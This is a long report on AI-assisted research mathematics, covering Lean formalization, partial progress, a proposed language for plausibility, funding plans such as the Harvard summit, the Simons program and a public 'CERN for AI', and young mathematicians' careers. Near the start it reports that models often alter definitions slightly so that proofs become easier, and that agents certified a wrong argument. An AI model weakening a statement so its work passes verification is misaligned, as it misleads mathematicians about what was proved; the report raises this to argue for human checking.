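Reading the statements is the part that nobody can skip. Suppose the theorem is that the square root of ab is at most the average of a and b, when neither is negative. An agent might write either of these lines:

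```
√(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2
√(a * b) ≤ a + b / 2
```

The second line lacks a pair of brackets, so Lean divides only b by 2. The resulting theorem is still true, so Lean will accept a proof of it, but it is weaker. If a and b are both 1, the first line gives an upper bound of 1 for the square root, and the second gives 1½.

The reader also has to check every definition in the statement, and every definition those depend on, down to the ones from Mathlib or another trusted library. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues, 2026), a case study by Taylor's group, found that models often make small changes to definitions that greatly simplify the proofs.

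Formalization time varies a lot. Armstrong formalized his own 145-page paper in about 36 hours, producing 270,000 lines of code. In March, when the models were weaker, Taylor's group took under 72 hours to formalize the solution to a problem they had worked on for a long time. Extending it to a much more general setting took six weeks, about as long as writing the proof carefully by hand, though they found the new way more instructive and more enjoyable.

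Other AI systems can't replace these checks. de Dios Pont and colleagues once had five independent agents certify an argument that turned out to be completely wrong. Another time, a model's reasoning about a major conjecture was correct but relied on a published paper with a gap. Compiling isn't enough either. *Paper2Lean* (Liang, 2026) describes a system that formalized 20 research papers. Every project compiled with no missing proofs, but people still had to review the results and repair statements that didn't match the papers.

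Formalizing a paper can reveal errors in it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that prompts the author whenever a statement has more than one reading or a correction would change a main result. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, five of the seven results didn't hold as printed. The tool found a case where a key formula gave 3/2 instead of 3/4, because the proof used an assumption that the paper never stated. It also listed 94 places where it had to choose a reading. The repairs mostly preserved the main results, but an author who only wants confirmation should expect to edit the paper.

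In one case, Taylor's group had a Lean certificate for an AI's technical construction within 48 hours but didn't feel that they had a proof. They then worked to understand the argument, generalize it and find the earlier work that the model had left out. With another paper, formalization improved their understanding, because the original proof was so hard to put into Lean that they looked for a more elementary one.

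### Partial progress and memory

In a March 2026 conversation with Patel, Tao compared AI models to machines that can jump higher than any person, let loose among cliffs in the dark. They either reach the top of a low wall or fall. They can't hold on partway up and pull other people up before jumping again. Two mathematicians working together make this kind of partial progress constantly, since each failed strategy shows them what to change in the next. A model also retains nothing about a problem after the session ends, and has gained no skill that would help with a related one.

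The newer tools provide some of these handholds. Lackenby's flawed proof was one, because the system had kept it with the reviewer's objection. Alpöge and Claude exchanged ideas about the Riemann hypothesis for six weeks. A formal proof is a firmer handhold. Taylor's group reached their general theorem by giving a model the verified proof of one case, asking it to prove a slightly more general case, verifying the new proof, and repeating. Taylor calls such results checkpoints and says they let people take bigger risks.

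Memory has improved in a similar way, through files that agents can reread. *PaperFormalizer* keeps a personal toolkit of verified results for each author, who decides what goes into it, so the next paper can reuse them. In *The Banach lattice Lean library*, Muñoz-Lahoz (2026) describes a library for a whole field. He asks the model only for small steps, so that he makes the design decisions himself and people can understand the code. After two months of part-time work, the library could support three research-level formalizations.

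Tao's request for places to publish partial progress and failures remains mostly unmet. The Co-Mathematician keeps its records of failed attempts in one user's workspace, where the next person to try the same problem can't see them. *PaperFormalizer* has a public website, but it is for verified papers. AI could make Tao's request easier to meet, because agents already write down what they tried, and other agents could search thousands of such records that no person would want to read.

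### A language for what is probably true

Lean can express a theorem and its proof, but it has no standard way to express that a conjecture is probably true or why a strategy looks promising. Tao would like a semi-formal language for this, though he called it "more of a wish than a plan". His example is the random model of the primes.

Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed from tables of primes that near a large number x, roughly one number in log x is prime. Near a million, that is about one in 13.8. The random model treats each number n as prime with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. The chance that n and n + 2 are both prime is then about 1/(log n)². The sum of these chances over all n is infinite, so the model predicts infinitely many twin primes. Up to a million, it predicts about 6,247 pairs.

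There are actually 8,169 pairs. The model's estimate is too low because it ignores divisibility. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so both are odd half the time, while independent dice would give a quarter. That doubles the estimate. The chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, compared with 4/9 for independent dice, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Doing the same for every prime gives a factor of about 1.32 and a new prediction of 8,248, which is within 1%. Up to 100 million, the corrected model predicts 440,368 pairs, and there are 440,312.

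Without the correction, the model also predicts infinitely many primes n for which n + 1 is prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. A language for plausibility would have to state the model, the corrections and the reason for each, or an AI could use the uncorrected model to argue for something false.

It would also have to express how much a successful prediction should count. Tao pointed out that Johannes Kepler found his law relating a planet's year to its distance from the Sun with data on only six planets. Johann Bode's rule for the distances of the planets started from the same planets and later matched Uranus and Ceres when astronomers discovered them. Simply counting successes would have made Bode's rule look good, but it didn't fit Neptune, which astronomers found afterward.

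Bayesian probability is a way to weigh evidence. Tao said that if the Riemann hypothesis were false, it would be a serious blow to the random model. Suppose somebody thinks the model has a 90% chance of being right, and that the hypothesis has a 99% chance of being true if the model is right and a 50% chance if it isn't. The proof in November would raise that person's confidence in the model to about 95%, and a counterexample would have cut it to about 15%. The starting numbers are guesses, and Tao sees this subjectivity as a difficulty.

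People have attempted parts of such a language. George Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) gives rules for judging conjectures, for example that a confirmed prediction counts for more if it was otherwise unlikely. Pólya meant the rules for people and didn't attach numbers to them. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) constructed an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and keeps revising it. They treat the probabilities as market prices and prove that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. This comes close to Tao's requirement that AI systems shouldn't be able to exploit the language. But the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and it produces only a number, while Tao wants something that can also express the argument.

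Mathematicians and AI systems can already discuss strategies in ordinary English, as Lackenby did, so research can continue without a special language for them. AI developers have a greater need for such a language, because they can train a model to find proofs by using Lean to check each attempt, but have nothing comparable for training it to judge which conjectures are worth believing. Tao suggested starting with simple AI systems that invent their own strategies for basic arithmetic. Researchers could then compare thousands of histories of mathematics instead of relying on the single human one.

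## The Harvard summit and other plans: who would build it and pay for it

A mathematician can formalize a paper with a $200-a-month subscription. A shared library or a public archive of failed attempts costs more, because people have to be paid to run it for years. Several groups of mathematicians drew up plans for such projects in autumn 2026. The broadest plan came from a summit that Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) held on October 22 and 23, two weeks after OpenAI's mass release. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry worked in five groups, on evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration with AI companies.

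### What the Harvard summit recommends

Harvard CMSA's report on the summit begins with ten top recommendations. None gives a sum of money or names an organization to do the work, and six are addressed only to "mathematicians" or "the community". Open-source tools had their own working group, but the ten recommendations don't mention these tools.

The advice on hiring and credit is more concrete, because a department can follow it without waiting for anyone else. The participants urged departments to start on what they could and admitted this might mean more work for faculty for a while.

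| Recommendation | Who could act on it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Let job applicants submit explanatory videos or statements about communication | Any hiring department | How much weight these carry |
| Accept research statements that leave out future plans | Any hiring department | Very little |
| Cite the most helpful account of a result, even if it wasn't the first | Any author | Whether journals will insist on it |
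| List who did what on papers by large groups | Any large project | Which roles hiring committees will count |
| Build connected, curated repositories | "The community" | Owner, host and budget |
| Build and maintain reusable formal libraries | "Subject experts" | Who pays them |
| Provide shared resources for large collaborations | "Mathematicians" | What the resources are and who provides them |

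Citing the account of a theorem that helps readers most would cost nothing, and it would narrow what Tao calls the incentive gap. Authors usually cite whoever proved the theorem first, so someone who publishes a clearer proof five years later gets little credit. If papers cited the most helpful account, a good expositor could collect citations for decades.

The participants also want committees to value partial progress and independent proofs, even when an AI has produced overlapping work. Mathematicians like Julia Stadlmann might benefit. She spent two years lowering the bound on gaps between primes to 240, and AI-assisted teams beat her result within days (Koukoulopoulos 2026, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*).

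The participants suggest that papers by large groups list roles such as analysis, validation and writing, as laboratory scientists do. The Equational Theories Project has already published such a list. If a paper doesn't separate the roles, all its authors should understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if Lean or an AI reviewer has accepted them.

A repository is much harder to set up than a new hiring rule. Somebody has to host the files, decide which of two competing definitions to recommend, and repair the links when a paper changes. The seven formalizers who published their own plan a week earlier at least proposed an owner, a nonprofit platform that mathematicians would control.

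It also matters who writes these plans. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the 24 participants in a sister meeting in September. Seven worked at Harvard, and all but one at American universities. Graduate students and postdocs spoke on a panel but were not among the 24. A department with fewer faculty may find the hiring advice harder to follow, since most of it replaces paper counts with slower kinds of judgment.

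### Who keeps the tools running now

Several kinds of organization now share the work, and hardly any have permanent funding. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) is a nonprofit that Leo de Moura co-founded in 2023 to develop Lean with a paid staff. Its founders planned it as a five-year effort, after which Lean should be able to support itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the Simons Foundation, a private charity that has supported mathematics for decades, has also paid for some of Lean's development.

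Mathlib depends mostly on volunteers. Its maintainers have to repair the code indefinitely, while grants for related work, such as Kevin Buzzard's for Fermat's Last Theorem, run out after a few years.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics in autumn 2025, despite what Avigad calls serious budgetary constraints. The institute helps mathematicians adopt proof assistants and AI. In October 2025, it and an older institute in Berkeley brought mathematicians together for a week to formalize material on partial differential equations in Lean (Roberts 2026, *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*). Unlike a finished formalization from a company, a workshop like this trains people who may later review code.

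Companies also contribute, usually on their own terms. Anthropic lent Buzzard a computer, and Math, Inc. gave the sphere-packing team a finished proof, but the mathematicians couldn't have demanded either.

### Money from the companies

On October 15, a week before the Harvard summit, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. The foundation will choose which researchers' proposals to support. The money will pay for workshops, conferences and other activities for examining AI-assisted results and developing standards for reviewing them.

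The $15 million is a mix of cash and resources. OpenAI pledged $5 million. Anthropic also committed $5 million, but that figure includes computing and access to Claude, according to 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026). Both companies will give grantees access to AI tools and computing. Less than $15 million is therefore available for salaries or travel.

If the whole sum went toward understanding OpenAI's October release, it would come to about $21,000 for each of the 722 papers. That might pay a postdoc for a few months, which is reasonable for one hard proof. But the program has other purposes, and AI systems will produce more papers. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem alone reportedly cost $10 million or more.

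The companies followed one recommendation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence by letting a nonprofit distribute the money. The group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has no authority over anyone. Under its founding announcement (Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, 2026), each company remains responsible for its own decisions. Melanie Matchett Wood, a member, told The Harvard Crimson that the group would advise any AI company that wanted help (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

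So far OpenAI has accepted advice that costs it money but declined a request that would have limited its research, which was to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. This is roughly what one would expect when advisers can't enforce their advice. The group can still publish its recommendations, so outsiders can see where a company didn't follow them.

### A CERN for AI-assisted science

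Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a number theorist in Montreal, wants governments to fund and own a strong AI system instead of relying on companies to lend theirs. He compares the idea to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries pay for together. In his proposal, researchers would get free basic access, with a simple chat interface and AI agents. Those who needed many agents or a lot of computing would apply for them, as astronomers apply for telescope time.

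Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons for not leaving the strongest AI with a few companies:

- Some scientific data is confidential, and researchers need to know who is accountable if it leaks.
- Unpublished ideas are sensitive too. Even the possibility that a company's model might reuse somebody's prompts makes researchers distrust it, as they did in the Navier–Stokes dispute.
- Companies compete to show spectacular results quickly, while scientists also need attribution, careful writing and understanding.
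- Access is unequal. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes solution with a model that nobody outside could use at any price.

A modest public system would help with most of this. A university consortium could run an open model on its own servers, so mathematicians could use it without sending their unpublished lemmas elsewhere. The consortium would also have no reason to rush out results for publicity. Fixing the unequal access would be expensive, because the public system would have to be about as good as the best private one.

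The comparison with CERN is weaker here because a particle collider remains useful for decades and no company builds a rival. An AI model can fall behind within months, so governments would have to keep paying for new ones. Tao said in a London lecture in July 2024 that academics couldn't compete in developing the biggest models. He thought public money would be better spent on lightweight models that run on a laboratory computer.

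Koukoulopoulos points out that governments are already spending on computing. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers. The European Union is offering up to €10 billion in public funding for as many as seven large AI computing centers, and expects to attract at least €20 billion more. He thinks the timing is good because Canada and the EU are moving closer together politically. But these budgets are for AI and computing in general, so mathematicians would have to compete for a share with industry and the other sciences.

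Mathematicians may have to ask early for a place in AI programs. In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (2026), Hofer, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, recalls hearing how Japan joined the Genesis Mission, an AI program of the US Department of Energy. According to notes from a July meeting at the National Academies, Japan joined on the condition that AI for mathematics would be a priority. Hofer takes this to mean that mathematics had no guaranteed place until somebody insisted. He worries that officials who believe AI will do all the mathematics will consult mathematicians only after making the important decisions.

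Subscriptions would cost much less. The $15 million from Simons and the companies would buy 6,250 years of a $200-a-month plan. Subscriptions wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models, but they would help students who now pay for public models themselves.

### National plans and Tao's own foundation

The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences released a report in October that covers much the same topics as Harvard's. According to the release that Tao (2026) quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the report's priorities include independent verification, access to AI capabilities, education, publishing and research assessment. Jon Keating and Ben Green, one of Tao's co-authors on the Freiman–Ruzsa proof, also convened a meeting at the Royal Society where British mathematicians discussed these questions. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden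 age?* (2026) reports a packed hall and more than 750 people online.

Brune and van Erven's *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (2026), the Dutch draft that adopted Tao's terms, starts with which decisions and responsibilities people should keep. They want mathematicians to decide which results belong in the canon and which questions deserve limited resources. They also argue that only people can take responsibility when a proof or a statistical model matters to the public, as in cryptography or vaccine testing, because society has ways to hold people accountable but not AI. They planned to revise the draft after a workshop on December 4. The draft is more a statement of values than a building plan, but a funder would need a statement of this kind before choosing what to build.

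Tao also co-founded the SAIR Foundation, which hosts his distillation challenge. SAIR can act quickly because it needs no agreement from departments or governments. It gives outsiders computing power, but only for a competition that its organizers designed.

| Plan | Who decides | Who pays | Access to strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard summit | Departments, funders and individual mathematicians | The top recommendations name no sum | Partnerships with companies, on terms still to settle |
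| Simons program | Simons Foundation | Simons, OpenAI and Anthropic | Grantees get the companies' tools and computing |
| Advisory Group | AI companies, after hearing the group's advice | Members work unpaid | The group offers none |
| CERN for AI-assisted science | A public body that doesn't exist yet | Governments, perhaps Canada's and the EU's | Free basic access, and more for approved projects |
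| SAIR's contest | SAIR and the contest's organizers | SAIR | Contestants use cheap open models |

Of the plans in the table, only the Simons program and SAIR's contest are funded, and no AI company runs either one. But SAIR's contest has one narrow purpose, and AI companies supply a large part of the Simons budget. If those companies lost interest in mathematics, the Simons program would have to shrink or find other donors.

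### Careers

People who don't yet have permanent jobs have the most to lose. Three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, planned to survey students in their department about AI so that they could write to the department's leaders. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered, almost all before OpenAI's October release.

*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of the young mathematicians surveyed said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% said more likely. About 77% felt less motivated to do research. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76% expected more trouble finding a job that could lead to tenure, and 81% had considered changing their plans, though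 only 8% had decided to.

The sample isn't representative, since people chose whether to answer and worried people may have been more likely to. The main question also recorded whether someone's chance of staying had risen or fallen, but not by how much, so someone whose chance fell from 60% to 55% counts the same as someone who is about to leave. Even if the true share were half as large, departments would still have reason to worry about who will referee papers and review formal libraries in ten years.

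Young mathematicians use AI even when they don't enjoy it. Of those who rated their experience, 55% disliked using it for research. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that more than 60% of those who used AI paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or roughly 45 people, spent $200 a month on the top subscription, largely because they feared falling behind.

Some respondents had also stopped talking about unfinished work. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof. The Harvard suggestion about research statements would help with this, because applicants who leave out future plans don't have to give every hiring committee a list of good problems. But the exchange of partial results that Tao wants will be hard to get, because mathematicians know that someone else with an AI could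 use a public archive of their failed attempts.

Hiring committees have long treated publication in a prestigious journal as a sign of a good paper, and good papers as a sign of a good mathematician. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, agrees with the emerging view that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI wrote. But if they do, a strong list of papers becomes weaker evidence of its author's ability, and someone other than the journals has to assess that ability.

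The Harvard participants would have committees look at exposition, new questions, formalization, and the upkeep of shared projects. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely more on talks and oral examination. Both take time. A committee that gave 300 applicants half an hour each would need 150 hours, before any reading. Conversation also favors confident, fluent English speakers, while a published theorem gave a shy student from an unknown university something to point to. Library work may be the fairest of the new criteria, because the repository records who wrote each contribution and what the reviewers said about it.

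Others would protect careers by rewarding work done without AI. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) quotes a proposal by Weinreich that departments reserve some positions for mathematicians who avoid AI and value AI-free papers more highly for tenure. The blog replies that it's unclear whether such papers could cite results that used AI. Since November, for example, an author could make a theorem unconditional by citing the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Committees would also struggle to check whether a paper was AI-free. The Harvard participants make the easier request that the community maintain ways to contribute that don't depend on AI.

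### Harris's objection

Michael Harris raised a more basic objection before most of these plans existed. Responding on Silicon Reckoner to Tao's January 2025 article, he granted that Tao made a good case for the technology but objected to how Tao described it. Tao saw "no reason why this sort of automation will not be achievable", as if it would arrive by itself. Harris replied that people in boardrooms decide what to develop, and that their main goal is a return on investment.

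The automation arrived, mostly faster than Tao expected, but this doesn't answer Harris's question of who would control it. Events have supported Harris, since AI companies chose to test their models on famous open problems and chose when to publish, and mathematicians had to react. Tao now argues that mathematicians should decide where AI may be used. Francesco Maggi makes the same point in a guest post on Tao's blog, *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (2026). He writes that "there are no inevitable outcomes", because the consequences also depend on how institutions take up the technology.

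Harris also disliked Tao's term "project manager" for the person who splits a proof into pieces for others. He thought it brought a corporate way of working into mathematics, which he compared to the French engineer Gaspard de Prony's workshop for computing tables of logarithms, where a few mathematicians at the top designed the work and many people below them added and subtracted. Harris cites a history that describes automation as a largely successful effort to move control from the people who operate machines to those who own them.

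The volunteers in Tao's projects don't fit this picture well. They picked their own tasks, could drop them at bedtime, and sometimes brought in ideas that the organizers lacked. AI agents can now do most of the work at the bottom of the pyramid, so mathematicians are less likely to become clerks, but newcomers may lose the small tasks through which people like Yaël Dillies and Shreyas Srinivas could join a research project. The owner of the agents would have even more control than Harris feared, since there would be no volunteers who could quit.

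Harris's complaint about the environment has had less attention. Tao mentioned energy once in the London lecture and not at all in the article. Harris would have applicants for NSF grants to mechanize mathematics estimate their energy use, water use and carbon emissions. None of the Harvard summit's ten top recommendations includes this. The requirement would be easy to add to an application form, and the Simons Foundation could ask for the estimates now.

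### Depending on a few companies

Maggi's worst case is a "dark age" in which discoveries continue but fewer and fewer people make them, and even those people understand them less. After a meeting at OpenAI's offices in August, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto also said there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Mathematicians depend less on the companies for checking proofs than for finding them. Lean and Mathlib are open source, and outsiders confirmed the Riemann proof within a day. Those outsiders needed powerful machines, though, so a public computing center could help mathematicians even if it never trained a model.

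Keeping understanding independent of the companies is harder, because people increasingly use the companies' models to read the companies' proofs, as Dana Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games paper. A student could learn a great deal this way, and an open model might eventually work just as well. But if the model is wrong about which step matters, only someone who learned the subject another way is likely to notice. Maggi therefore thinks society will need many more mathematicians, which would cost far more than any program now funded.
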